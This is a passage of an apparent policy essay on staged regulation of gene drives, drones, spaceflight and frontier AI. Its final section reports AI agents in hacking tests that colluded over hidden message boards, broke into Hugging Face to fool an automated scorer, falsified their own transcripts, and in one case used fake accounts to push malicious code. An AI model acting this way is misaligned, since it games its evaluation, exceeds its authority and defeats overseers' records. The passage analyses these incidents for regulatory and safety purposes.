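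WHO suggests that developers consider testing a self-limiting version before a self-spreading one. Those tests would show how well modified mosquitoes survive, mate and disperse, and the results should largely apply to the self-spreading version. A regulator would still have to decide on the first self-spreading release without evidence of how far the drive would spread or what would happen to other species if the mosquito declined across a whole region. These effects are the hardest to reverse.

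### Burkina Faso, 2025

Target Malaria used staged testing in Burkina Faso. After releasing sterile males, it planned to release fertile males that had no gene drive but carried a modification that makes nearly all their offspring male. Only female mosquitoes bite, so the released males could not transmit malaria. Target Malaria lists the permits and orders in sequence.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
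| 11 July | The national biosafety agency authorizes the release |
| 15 July | The environmental assessment agency gives a favourable opinion |
| 11 August | Researchers release the males at the village of Souroukoudingan |
| 18 August | The authorities order the team to suspend all its activities |
| 22 August | The research ministry announces that it has ended the project |

A health ethics committee and the villages at the field sites had also agreed. The trial involved about 16,000 male mosquitoes (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*). On 18 August police sealed the laboratories of the national research institute that ran the trial and searched everyone there, on the grounds that they might be carrying mosquitoes in their pockets. Staff killed the mosquitoes left in the laboratory, and the government sent a team to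 spray the village with insecticide.

It is less clear why the government ended the project. Patinvoh (2025) noted in *Burkina* that the ministry gave no reasons when it announced the decision. The library database EBSCO's summary of Kupferschmidt's article mentions a disinformation campaign and reports that the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research, but the summary is weak evidence because it also gets the year of the release wrong. Critics had also objected publicly. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* names a national coalition that monitors biotechnology and had strongly criticized the release. The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* (2025) lists ecological risk, ethics and a lack of transparency among the complaints. None of these accounts mentions anyone being hurt.

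There is no public sign that the project has resumed. The government has continued with older methods, and in September 2026 it launched another round of a national campaign against mosquito breeding sites (Sagbe 2026, *Lutte antivectorielle*).

Supporters of gene drives can fairly complain that the team obtained its permits and lost the project anyway. Approval from regulators and villagers did not secure the state's lasting consent, and a staged plan that takes a decade has to survive changes of government and political mood. The case also shows why the order of the stages matters. Burkina Faso's government changed its mind a week after the release, and because the mosquitoes had no drive, the modification should have faded even without the spraying. If the government had changed its mind a year after the release of a self-spreading drive, closing a laboratory and spraying one village would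 have achieved little.

### Votes on a moratorium

Campaign groups have asked for a worldwide moratorium on gene drive releases since at least 2016. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Egypt in 2018 and chose conditions instead. They called on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider a release, even for research, only after a scientifically sound assessment of that case and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, governments should also seek or obtain the consent, or the approval and involvement, of the indigenous peoples and local communities it might affect.

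Both sides could claim success. The conditions cover experiments, which pleased opponents, but each government judges for itself whether it has met them. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves a government some room to decide whose consent it needs.

In 2024 the parties to the treaty's biosafety protocol adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the guidance as a turning point in its *Outcome Statement* (2024). The parties found it harder to agree on synthetic biology, the wider field that includes gene drives. Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the technology, reported in August 2026 that much of a draft decision was still in dispute. The parties adopted decisions on both synthetic biology and risk assessment in October, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity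 Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

The closest vote came in October 2025 at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, campaign groups and indigenous peoples' organizations. A motion titled *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* failed by one vote. It called on members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that can reproduce in nature, including those with gene drives, but would have allowed contained research to continue.

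The motion had a clear scope but a weak test for ending the moratorium. The moratorium would have lasted until the IUCN's congress "formally votes to decide otherwise", but the motion did not specify what evidence should persuade the congress. An alternative wording would have allowed releases once "robust risk assessment frameworks" existed for this use. That is closer to a real test, though members would have had to agree on what "robust" meant. Neither version specified how contained research could settle ecological questions that arise only outdoors.

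The same congress adopted a policy of judging each case separately. IUCN (2025) says the policy neither supports nor opposes synthetic biology, and that it includes the principle of free, prior and informed consent. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* carried a statement welcoming the result because research into new health tools could continue.

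Neither outcome would have bound national regulators, so one vote made little legal difference, but it may have mattered in practice. Lanzaro and Kormos complain that officials in countries considering a trial look abroad for expert guidance and find a confusing set of documents. A moratorium from a respected conservation body would have been much easier to follow than a framework for weighing each case.

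### Consent, borders and deaths from malaria

People living near a trial of modified mosquitoes cannot individually opt out, as they could refuse a new drug. WHO therefore recommends that the community discuss the trial and decide together whether to authorize it. Researchers also need individual consent from anyone who gives blood samples or identifiable household data.

This is workable for a village, and Target Malaria did it. It is much harder for a drive that may cross several countries, because the people at the release site would be deciding for others who were never asked. Lanzaro and Kormos expect the first trial to happen when one country's leaders boldly choose to go first, and want that country's authorities to regulate it. That is a reasonable rule for mosquitoes whose modification soon disappears, but a government that released a self-spreading drive on the mainland would also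 be choosing for its neighbours. The biosafety protocol requires governments to notify countries that an unintended crossing might affect, but notification gives those countries little choice.

On the other side are the deaths during any delay, which Lanzaro and Kormos put at 600,000 a year. This overstates the cost of postponing a trial, since the trial itself would save few people and the drive might not work. Suppose that it has a one in five chance of working and would then prevent half of those deaths. If each year's delay in testing also delays its use by a year, the expected cost is

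0.2 × 300,000 = 60,000 lives

That is a tenth of their figure and still an enormous loss. It would be smaller if other methods were steadily reducing malaria. Burkina Faso's reported malaria deaths fell from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). One year doesn't establish a trend, and the count may miss many deaths. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* puts the country's deaths at close to 30,000 a year, which probably includes estimates of deaths that clinics never recorded.

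The deaths are a strong reason to speed up the work that does not risk an irreversible release. Governments could approve trials of drive-free mosquitoes sooner, pay for ecological surveys before any release, and negotiate with their neighbours while laboratory tests continue. If they left those negotiations until a drive was ready, each year of talks could result in the full number of deaths calculated above.

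They are a weaker reason to let one country decide alone, because a release that caused a regional dispute could delay gene drives much longer than the talks would have. A fair condition for the first self-spreading release would be agreement from the countries the drive could plausibly reach within a few years. Burkina Faso borders six countries, and its mosquitoes belong to populations that extend well beyond them. São Tomé and Príncipe would need to consult mainly Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, which is another good reason to start on an island.

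## Revising the rules as flights accumulate

Drones, unlike gene drives, are easy to stop, so a regulator can write a first rule for them with little evidence and correct it later, as long as somebody collects better evidence. The United States has tried two opposite ways of learning from use. The FAA began with narrow permissions for drones and widened them. Congress barred the FAA from writing most rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft until companies had gained experience.

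### Drones, one permission at a time

In its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), the FAA calls its method "crawl-walk-run". Small early operations are supposed to supply the data for larger ones.

| Step | What it allows | Data it produced | Use in the next rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions, from 2014 | Flights by named companies | Monthly flight reports | Very little |
| Part 107, 2016 | Drones under 55 pounds, in the pilot's sight | Reports of serious accidents, but no flight hours | Limited, because they give no accident rate |
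| Waivers, from 2016 | Departures from Part 107, such as night flights | Experience with standard conditions | Yes for night flights, unclear for flights beyond sight |
| Pilot programmes, from 2017 | Trials with state, local and tribal governments | Over 70,000 flights in the second programme | Disputed |
| Part 108, proposed in 2025 | Routine flights beyond the pilot's sight | None yet | |

The FAA learned little from the exemptions before it wrote Part 107. It granted the first ones to film companies in September 2014 and proposed the general rule in February 2015, when those companies had been flying for at most five months. The FAA did not need much flight evidence for the rule, because the rule limited the harm from a crash by keeping drones low, light, in sight and away from people.

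Part 107 also requires operators to report any crash that seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to other people's property. It does not require them to report how many hours they fly, so the FAA can count accidents but cannot calculate a rate per flight hour from these reports.

Most of the early waivers were for flying at night. The FAA kept attaching the same main conditions, which were extra training and a bright anti-collision light, and in 2021 it made them a general rule. Pilots who met the conditions no longer needed a waiver.

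Waivers for flying beyond the pilot's sight have lasted much longer. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 of them by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An advisory committee reported on a general rule in March 2022. Congress set a deadline of September 2024 for a draft. Robbins (2025), testifying for the drone industry's trade association, complained that 39 months after the committee's report, the FAA had still not published a draft. The FAA published it in August 2025.

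### What the pilot programmes measured

The first pilot programme ran from 2017 to 2020. An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2022) found that problems with planning and data requirements had hindered the programme. The second programme, BEYOND, recorded 70,563 flights by the end of its first phase in 2024, 48,383 of them beyond the pilot's sight.

Those flights provide less relevant exposure than their number suggests. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that a second audit found fewer than 763 of them took place without a visual observer, a person who watches the sky for other aircraft. (BVLOS stands for beyond visual line of sight.) Flights without observers most resemble routine delivery, since a company cannot afford to post observers along every route.

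Even if all 763 flights had gone perfectly, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the accident rate at one in 254 flights. At that rate, a million flights would produce about 3,900 accidents. The audit cites a forecast of more than a million operations beyond sight by 2027. Counting all 48,383 flights would lower the upper bound to 62 accidents per million, but only if flights with observers are a fair guide to flights without them.

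The flights were also less varied than one might expect from the total, because two participants flew 95% of those beyond the pilot's sight, according to DroneLife's (2025) account of the same audit. The count of 763 may also be too low, since the FAA's records listed observers on one operator's flights, but the operator told the auditors there were none.

The auditors concluded that the FAA was not using comprehensive data to inform its rulemaking. In August 2026 the Department of Transportation said BEYOND's data had informed the coming rule. Both could be true, because officials can learn from a trial without calculating anything, but they would have struggled to get a reliable accident rate from these records.

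Keeping better records would take operators little time. In 2024 the FAA expected monthly flight reports from only about 15 organizations, and it estimated in *Agency Information Collection Activities* that each report would take an hour. If operators filed a report every month for each of 1,000 waivers, the total would be 12,000 hours a year, or 12 hours per waiver.

The proposed Part 108 would replace these waivers with two kinds of approval. According to an FAA summary, operators with small fleets and lower-risk flights would need a permit, and those with higher-risk flights would need a certificate. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects routine flights of this kind to transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics.

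The trade site DroneXL points out that the proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds. That is 24 times the weight limit in Part 107, so experience with small drones is weak evidence about the heaviest ones. The two-level approval helps only if the FAA requires evidence from drones of similar weight before it grants a certificate.

Operators who already have waivers may also lose out. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), summarizing the public comments, reports that industry groups saw no clear way for these operators to move to the new system and wanted credit for their safety records. Before the draft appeared, the FAA's head of rulemaking told Commercial UAV News that the final rule would include either a clause protecting existing permissions or a route into the new ones. Giving credit for a safe record is sensible, but the FAA can do it only if someone has counted the operator's flights.

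### Who gives way?

Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this in some places. In *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened the proposal for comment, the FAA explains that drones would have "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft" except when the crewed aircraft is

- broadcasting its position electronically,
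- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports,
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or
- over the most densely populated areas.

A drone can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position. It needs cameras, microphones or ground radar to detect one that doesn't, and these add weight or cost. Some commenters told the FAA that this equipment was too expensive and its value unproven. The proposal would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of a non-broadcasting aircraft would have to stay clear of the drone.

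The pilot often could not do that. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters may legally fly without a transmitter, and the FAA generally bars drones from using the same system because so many signals could overload it. The pilot would therefore have to spot the drone by eye.

Suppose a crop duster flying at 140 miles per hour meets a drone coming the other way at 60. FAA guidance allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognize the danger and avoid it. The two would close 1.1 kilometres in that time, and few people could see a small drone from that distance. A rule requiring pilots to give way to drones would therefore do little to prevent collisions, and would mostly determine who was to blame for them.

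The waiver flights do little to resolve this. GAO found that most of the waivers rely on receiving other aircraft's broadcasts, so the flights mainly test how well drones avoid aircraft that broadcast. Crewed aircraft also generally had priority during these flights. Even a perfect record would provide little evidence about encounters with aircraft that don't broadcast when drones have priority.

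More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Many commenters wanted aircraft at low altitude to carry a transmitter, perhaps a cheap portable one. Others thought that drone companies, as the newcomers, should pay to detect everyone else. The FAA had considered requiring the standard transmitter below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost.

Portable transmitters look like the best long-term answer because they would make the hidden aircraft visible, though some military and police aircraft may still fly without broadcasting. Until the devices are common, the FAA could keep requiring drones to give way, lifting the requirement area by area as pilots adopt the transmitters. That would slow delivery companies, but it would fit the agency's step-by-step method better than reversing the rule across most low-altitude airspace at once.

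The White House office that reviews regulations received the final rule on 10 July 2026 and still had it on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The legal deadline was 7 December. The 1 February deadline that President Trump had set by executive order had already passed.

### Spaceflight and informed consent

The FAA limits the risk that a launch poses to people on the ground. For passengers, Congress decided in 2004 to require informed consent instead. Before they agree to fly, the company must tell them in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

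The same law barred the FAA for eight years from proposing most rules for their safety. Supporters call this a learning period, meant to let companies try different designs without having to meet rules that might suit only one of them.

The FAA could still protect passengers indirectly. Its *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) requires pilots to hold a pilot certificate and bars paying customers from flying the vehicle. The agency justified such requirements by pointing out that a bad pilot could endanger people on the ground.

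An exception for known dangers also lets the FAA restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or that contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of death or serious injury. The FAA must identify the event when it issues the rule. Congress thus wrote into law the old practice of making rules after accidents, and extended it to near misses.

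The exception first applied in October 2014, when SpaceShipTwo broke up over California on a test flight for Virgin Galactic. The co-pilot had unlocked the craft's movable tail too early, at about 0.8 times the speed of sound instead of 1.4. The tail swung up while the rocket was still firing, and the craft came apart. The co-pilot died and the pilot was badly hurt.

The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the builder, Scaled Composites, for not protecting the vehicle against a single human error. The FAA had already noticed that the builder's hazard analysis did not deal properly with human error, but had granted a waiver instead of insisting on a better analysis.

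The FAA wrote no new rule after the crash. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) notes that the exception permits a rule but does not require one, and that the investigators did not recommend any. Virgin Galactic added a device to stop pilots from unlocking the tail too early, so a rule about that feature might have achieved little. Requiring every company to guard against single errors would have been more useful, but harder to fit under an exception for specific features and practices.

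A year after the crash, Congress extended the learning period by eight years, to 2023. It had already moved the end date from 2012 to 2015, and it later moved it to January 2025 in several short steps (an earlier Congressional Research Service paper lists the first two). In December 2024 a defence bill moved the date to 1 January 2028, where it remained in November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). If the learning period ends then, it will have lasted 23 years instead of the original eight.

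### Did anyone learn?

Three American companies can now fly people to space. By May 2025, they and their predecessors had flown 51 licensed or permitted missions, and no passenger or government astronaut had died on any of them.

Suborbital vehicles have flown too few times for their record to show how safe they are. Of 36 flights, one ended in a death, a rate of 2.8%. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 8, even assuming all the vehicles are equally safe. Informed consent gives passengers little protection because the company does not know how large a risk it is asking them to accept.

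NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to show by calculation that the chance of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 810 flights without a loss. GAO reported 12 commercial operations with people on board in 2023, and at that pace 810 flights would take about 67 years.

The FAA's industry advisers argued that companies would not be ready for regulation until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". Based on the arithmetic, they seem to have been right about the time, but such a long delay is a reason not to wait. A regulator who will not have a useful accident record for decades has to rely on engineering analysis and precursors, as the FAA already does to protect the public.

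Data on precursors would help most if companies shared it, but the learning period did little to get them to do so. RAND reported to Congress in 2023 that firms might hold back mishap data to protect their trade secrets. Space companies also lack the legal protection that airlines have for safety data they volunteer to the government. RAND did not find that the learning period itself had helped to produce industry standards, measures of progress or readiness for regulation.

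The FAA also called the progress on standards disappointing. An industry committee replied in April 2025 that the pace matched "the minimal growth of the industry", and saw no urgent need for a new framework. That reasonably explains the small number of standards, but not why Congress extended the period so often without setting a test for ending it. The FAA had published a list of signs of readiness in 2017, but without targets, so either side could interpret the list as it liked.

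The best argument for the learning period is that early rules can preserve early designs. A SpaceX executive warned that rules on occupant safety could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage". This is plausible, because a winged craft with two pilots is very different from an automated capsule. But Congress could have barred rules about design while requiring companies to report failures and share the lessons. Engineers would still have been free to experiment, and everyone would have had more information to learn from.

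The FAA said in 2024 that, without another extension, its first rules would take effect around April 2028, three or four years after the period was then due to end. If the period ends in 2028, the same gap would put the first rules in 2031 or later.

### Writing a rule that can change

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen found few American safety and environmental programmes that both revise their rules as knowledge improves and arrange to get that knowledge. Both practices matter. The drone programmes collected data without a clear plan for using them, and the spaceflight law set an end date without a plan for collecting enough data.

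Long flights by twin-engine airliners are a better model. From 1953, American airliners with two engines had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport in case one engine failed. The FAA began allowing aircraft with sufficiently reliable engines to fly up to 120 minutes away in 1985 and 180 in 1988. It now applies these limits to the worldwide fleet of each combination of aircraft and engine.

| Flying time from an airport | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours |
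|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 |

An engine shutdown is a precursor with an obvious link to disaster. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, an aircraft that loses one engine three hours from an airport has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of losing the other on the way, if the failures are independent. A manufacturer that relies on service experience needs at least 250,000 engine hours, which would include about five shutdowns at that rate. That is enough to estimate the rate roughly without waiting for a crash. Manufacturers must report shutdowns, and if the rate rises above the limit, they must investigate and propose a remedy.

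Regulators have added requirements to register drones and broadcast their identity, but they have mostly loosened the limits on where and how drones may fly. They face more pressure to loosen limits than to tighten them, because companies apply for permission to do more and nobody applies for tighter limits.

This matters even if each decision to loosen is based on data. Suppose a regulator accepts one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours and reviews each fleet after every 1,000 hours, relaxing its limits if there were no losses. A fleet with twice the acceptable rate has a 14% chance of passing any one review by luck. Over ten reviews, it has a 77% chance of passing at least once, so it will probably get looser limits, and it will keep them if nothing reverses the change.

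The regulator could also tighten the limits after any review with four or more losses. The dangerous fleet would then be about as likely to face tighter limits as looser ones at each review. A fleet that just met the standard would have a 37% chance of looser limits and a 2% chance of tighter ones.

Review dates are hard to enforce. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality limits every five years, with advice from independent scientists. After a disputed limit on fine particles in 1997, Congress paid for a large research programme, and the agency used the growing evidence to set a stricter limit in 2012. But its decisions on particles came more than five years apart, in 1987, 1997, 2006 and 2012, and campaigners had to sue to speed up some of them.

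A late review helps whoever prefers the existing rule, which for air pollution was usually industry. In spaceflight, Congress kept the FAA from acting by granting an extension, which took only a clause in a larger bill. A measurable target would have forced members to explain what the companies still had to learn, though it would not have stopped Congress from granting the extension.

Waivers need their own trigger for reconsidering the rules. For example, once the FAA has granted 100 waivers with nearly the same conditions, it could be required to propose a general rule within a year or publish its reasons for not doing so. The number is arbitrary, but without one an agency can keep approving exceptions indefinitely.

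The agency also has to be able to act on what it learns. The FAA's space office has often had fewer staff than its budget allowed, and the agency closed its standing committee of industry advisers in 2025. In March 2026, GAO still listed its request for a complete drone strategy as unfulfilled.

Stopping one operator is much quicker than changing a rule. The FAA may suspend an operator's licence after a launch that kills or seriously injures someone, if more flights would probably do the same. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) notes that the suspension must be as brief as possible. A regulator can get some of that speed for a whole industry by writing automatic limits into the original rule, such as a maximum rate at which drones may lose control.

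## Which warning signs frontier AI rules can use

A rule that grounds drones after too many losses of control works because operators can log both the failures and the flight hours. Since July 2026, regulators of frontier AI have also had failures to count, but they know much less about how much use produced those failures or how close any of them came to killing people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

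In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models. It set exercises for tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can use software tools and act without a person approving each step. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents had received exercises that turned out to be impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. They recognized that the attack was outside their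 task and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

The attack had its own precursors. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and on 26 June a model gained administrator access to the internal system that the agents later used to communicate. If OpenAI had noticed and reported the message boards at the time, a regulator would have had at least five weeks' warning.

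Other developers soon reported similar events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in one of those runs the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

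The table shows how much the apparent rate depends on what counts as exposure.

| Count | Incidents | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK test of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs with internet access | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 | 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests that might have had internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

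The last figure is the least informative, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. The wider search was still worth doing, because the first had missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and the second found no others as serious. The British figure is high partly because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. A regulator who wanted a usable rate would have to specify which runs to count, for example only those in which the model had an opportunity to break into something.

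None of these incidents is the kind of disaster that AI laws are mainly meant to prevent. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. To count, the incident must also involve a model that helped make a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. No publicly recorded incident meets this definition.

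### 30,000 years without a catastrophe

Suppose a regulator capped a frontier model's chance of causing such a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per year of use. With 50 models in use, that limit would allow one catastrophe every 200 years on average. By the rule of three, showing that models meet the limit would take 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years with 50 models in use.

Developers replace their models long before that. If each model stays in use for six months, the record would have to combine 60,000 different models, and the early ones would be poor evidence about the later ones. Three years without a catastrophe would show only that the rate for all models together is below about one a year.

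Evaluators have relied on much shorter records. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, it gave some weight to the model's first weeks of public use without a major incident. Six weeks is about 0.12 model-years, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of 26 catastrophes a year. Those weeks were therefore reasonable evidence that the model did not often misbehave badly, but almost no evidence about rare disasters.

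Counting conversations instead of model-years produces much larger numbers, but the conversations are not independent trials. Copies of the same model are likely to react in the same way to the same unusual situation. Of the 533 agents METR studied that were already using the message board when the attack on Hugging Face took off, more than 90% quickly joined in. A safety calculation that treated these as 533 independent decisions would have put the chance of so many agents joining close to zero.

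### Would an analog or a calculation do better?

For some misuse of AI, regulators can start from a known hazard. Cyberattacks are common enough that insurers and police have figures on who the attackers are, how often they succeed and how much the damage costs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides nine kinds of attack into steps and uses experts' estimates of how much a model with a given test score would help with each step. This resembles the calculation for a rocket launch, but uses expert opinion where the FAA would use flight records.

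A model that acts against its developer's wishes may be most like a dishonest employee, who also has legitimate access to the company's systems. Companies guard against fraud by requiring two people to approve a payment, since most people will not join a colleague in a crime. The July incident showed that AI agents can differ from employees in this respect. If nine in ten agents will join an attack that others have started, having one agent check another protects a company much less than the figures for human fraud would suggest. The check would be stronger if the second agent were a different model, although several models took part in OpenAI's tests.

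A calculated risk limit is possible in principle. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt a deadly attack, that a new model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average:

10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100 extra deaths a year

If each of the three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from 4 to 2,700. Even that margin of error is optimistic for events that have hardly ever happened. In the launch calculation, the failure probability might be wrong by a factor of two, but the size of the debris and the number of people below were much better known.

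*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a compromise in which companies first decide how much risk is too much, then use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and make most of their decisions by testing for those capabilities. Test results are easier to check than risk estimates. But to work out which capabilities are too dangerous, someone still has to judge how much a capability adds to the risk.

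The FRONTIER Act sets no numerical limit on risk. Under the Act, a model's risk is acceptable if precautions are good enough that the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. An evaluator could therefore accept a high risk from a model with large expected benefits, whereas the FAA's limit on expected casualties does not change with the satellite's value. The comparison would also depend on estimates as uncertain as the one above.

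Scoring the incidents the way nuclear precursors are scored has the same difficulty. To kill people, the agents in the July attack would have needed a target that lives depended on, a reason to damage it, and enough time before somebody cut them off. Engineers have tested diesel generators thousands of times, but nobody has comparable data on how often agents have a reason to cause damage. The chance of such an incident becoming a catastrophe might be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and there isn't enough evidence so far to tell which figure is closer.

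Regulators can still rank the incidents. The July attack looks more serious than Anthropic's four cases because hundreds of agents cooperated and some tampered with the records of their own actions. Such a ranking is probably more reliable than any rate calculated from it, as with the reactor precursors of the 1970s.

### Which incidents developers must report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. At a hearing in August 2026, a state official said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and the outside investigators.

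This could happen because the law's definition counts theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model only if it results in death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one is injured, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found that the agents tampered with their records to fool the automated scorer and, as far as their reasoning showed, not to fool people. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the law covers that tampering.

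The table compares California's law with the 22 July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act and the European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Only if someone dies or is injured | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Only if someone dies or is injured | Through its effects, such as a cyberattack | Yes |
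| Deceiving the developer to escape controls | If catastrophic risk is materially higher | Not a separate category | If catastrophic risk is materially higher |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | European AI Office | Department of Commerce |

New York's RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, which go to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a developer to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

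The definitions that determine whether the law requires a report matter more than the deadlines for filing one. Early on 11 July, agents found the weakness that let them into Hugging Face, and about 700 had joined the attack by that afternoon. Even a 72-hour deadline would have been too slow to stop them. A report is useful because it lets a regulator and other developers prevent the next attack, and it would do that almost as well after fifteen days as after three.

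By that standard the FRONTIER Act is a clear improvement, because only one of its four kinds of critical safety incident requires actual harm. But it does not define loss of control. A developer could argue that agents whose access it eventually cut off were never out of control, or that a model behaved as its instructions allowed and the test was at fault. Anthropic made a similar argument to the second in a letter to Congress, which called its incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later walked the letter back, according to a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach real systems, but not why they broke into them.

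The bill also leaves out safeguard failures. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). This resembles the nuclear plant's broken generator, the kind of hidden fault that nuclear operators have to report. The disclosure describes no stolen weights, harm, loss of control or deception by a model, so it would probably not count as a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act either.

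SB 53 and the bill both have a second reporting channel that might catch some of this. Every three months by default, large developers must send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53 does not prescribe how developers should assess or manage risk, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. One company's summary may therefore list every failed safeguard while another's mentions none.

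Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would be confidential, and from 2028 Congress would receive a yearly report with anonymous totals. Confidentiality encourages companies to report candidly, but totals would not have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, who needed to know what had gone wrong at Davis-Besse. The Department of Commerce could send developers an account of each incident that leaves out the company's name and any technical details an attacker could copy.

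The July investigation also shows why voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a duty to report. OpenAI was unusually generous in giving METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it set the dates that the investigators could study. The agreed questions excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the company's safeguards had worked. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledged that it was wary of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. Aviation investigators do not have this concern, because they do not need an airline's permission to investigate.

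Investigators will also need records that the agents cannot change. An operator might falsify a drone's flight log, and with AI agents there is the added risk that the agent itself does it. METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined and could not rule out that it had missed more elaborate ones.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September 2026, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). A pact could start sooner than a new law, but it would again let each company decide what to disclose.

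### Capability tests

Regulators could get an earlier warning by testing models' capabilities before anything goes wrong. In the British test, for example, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time.

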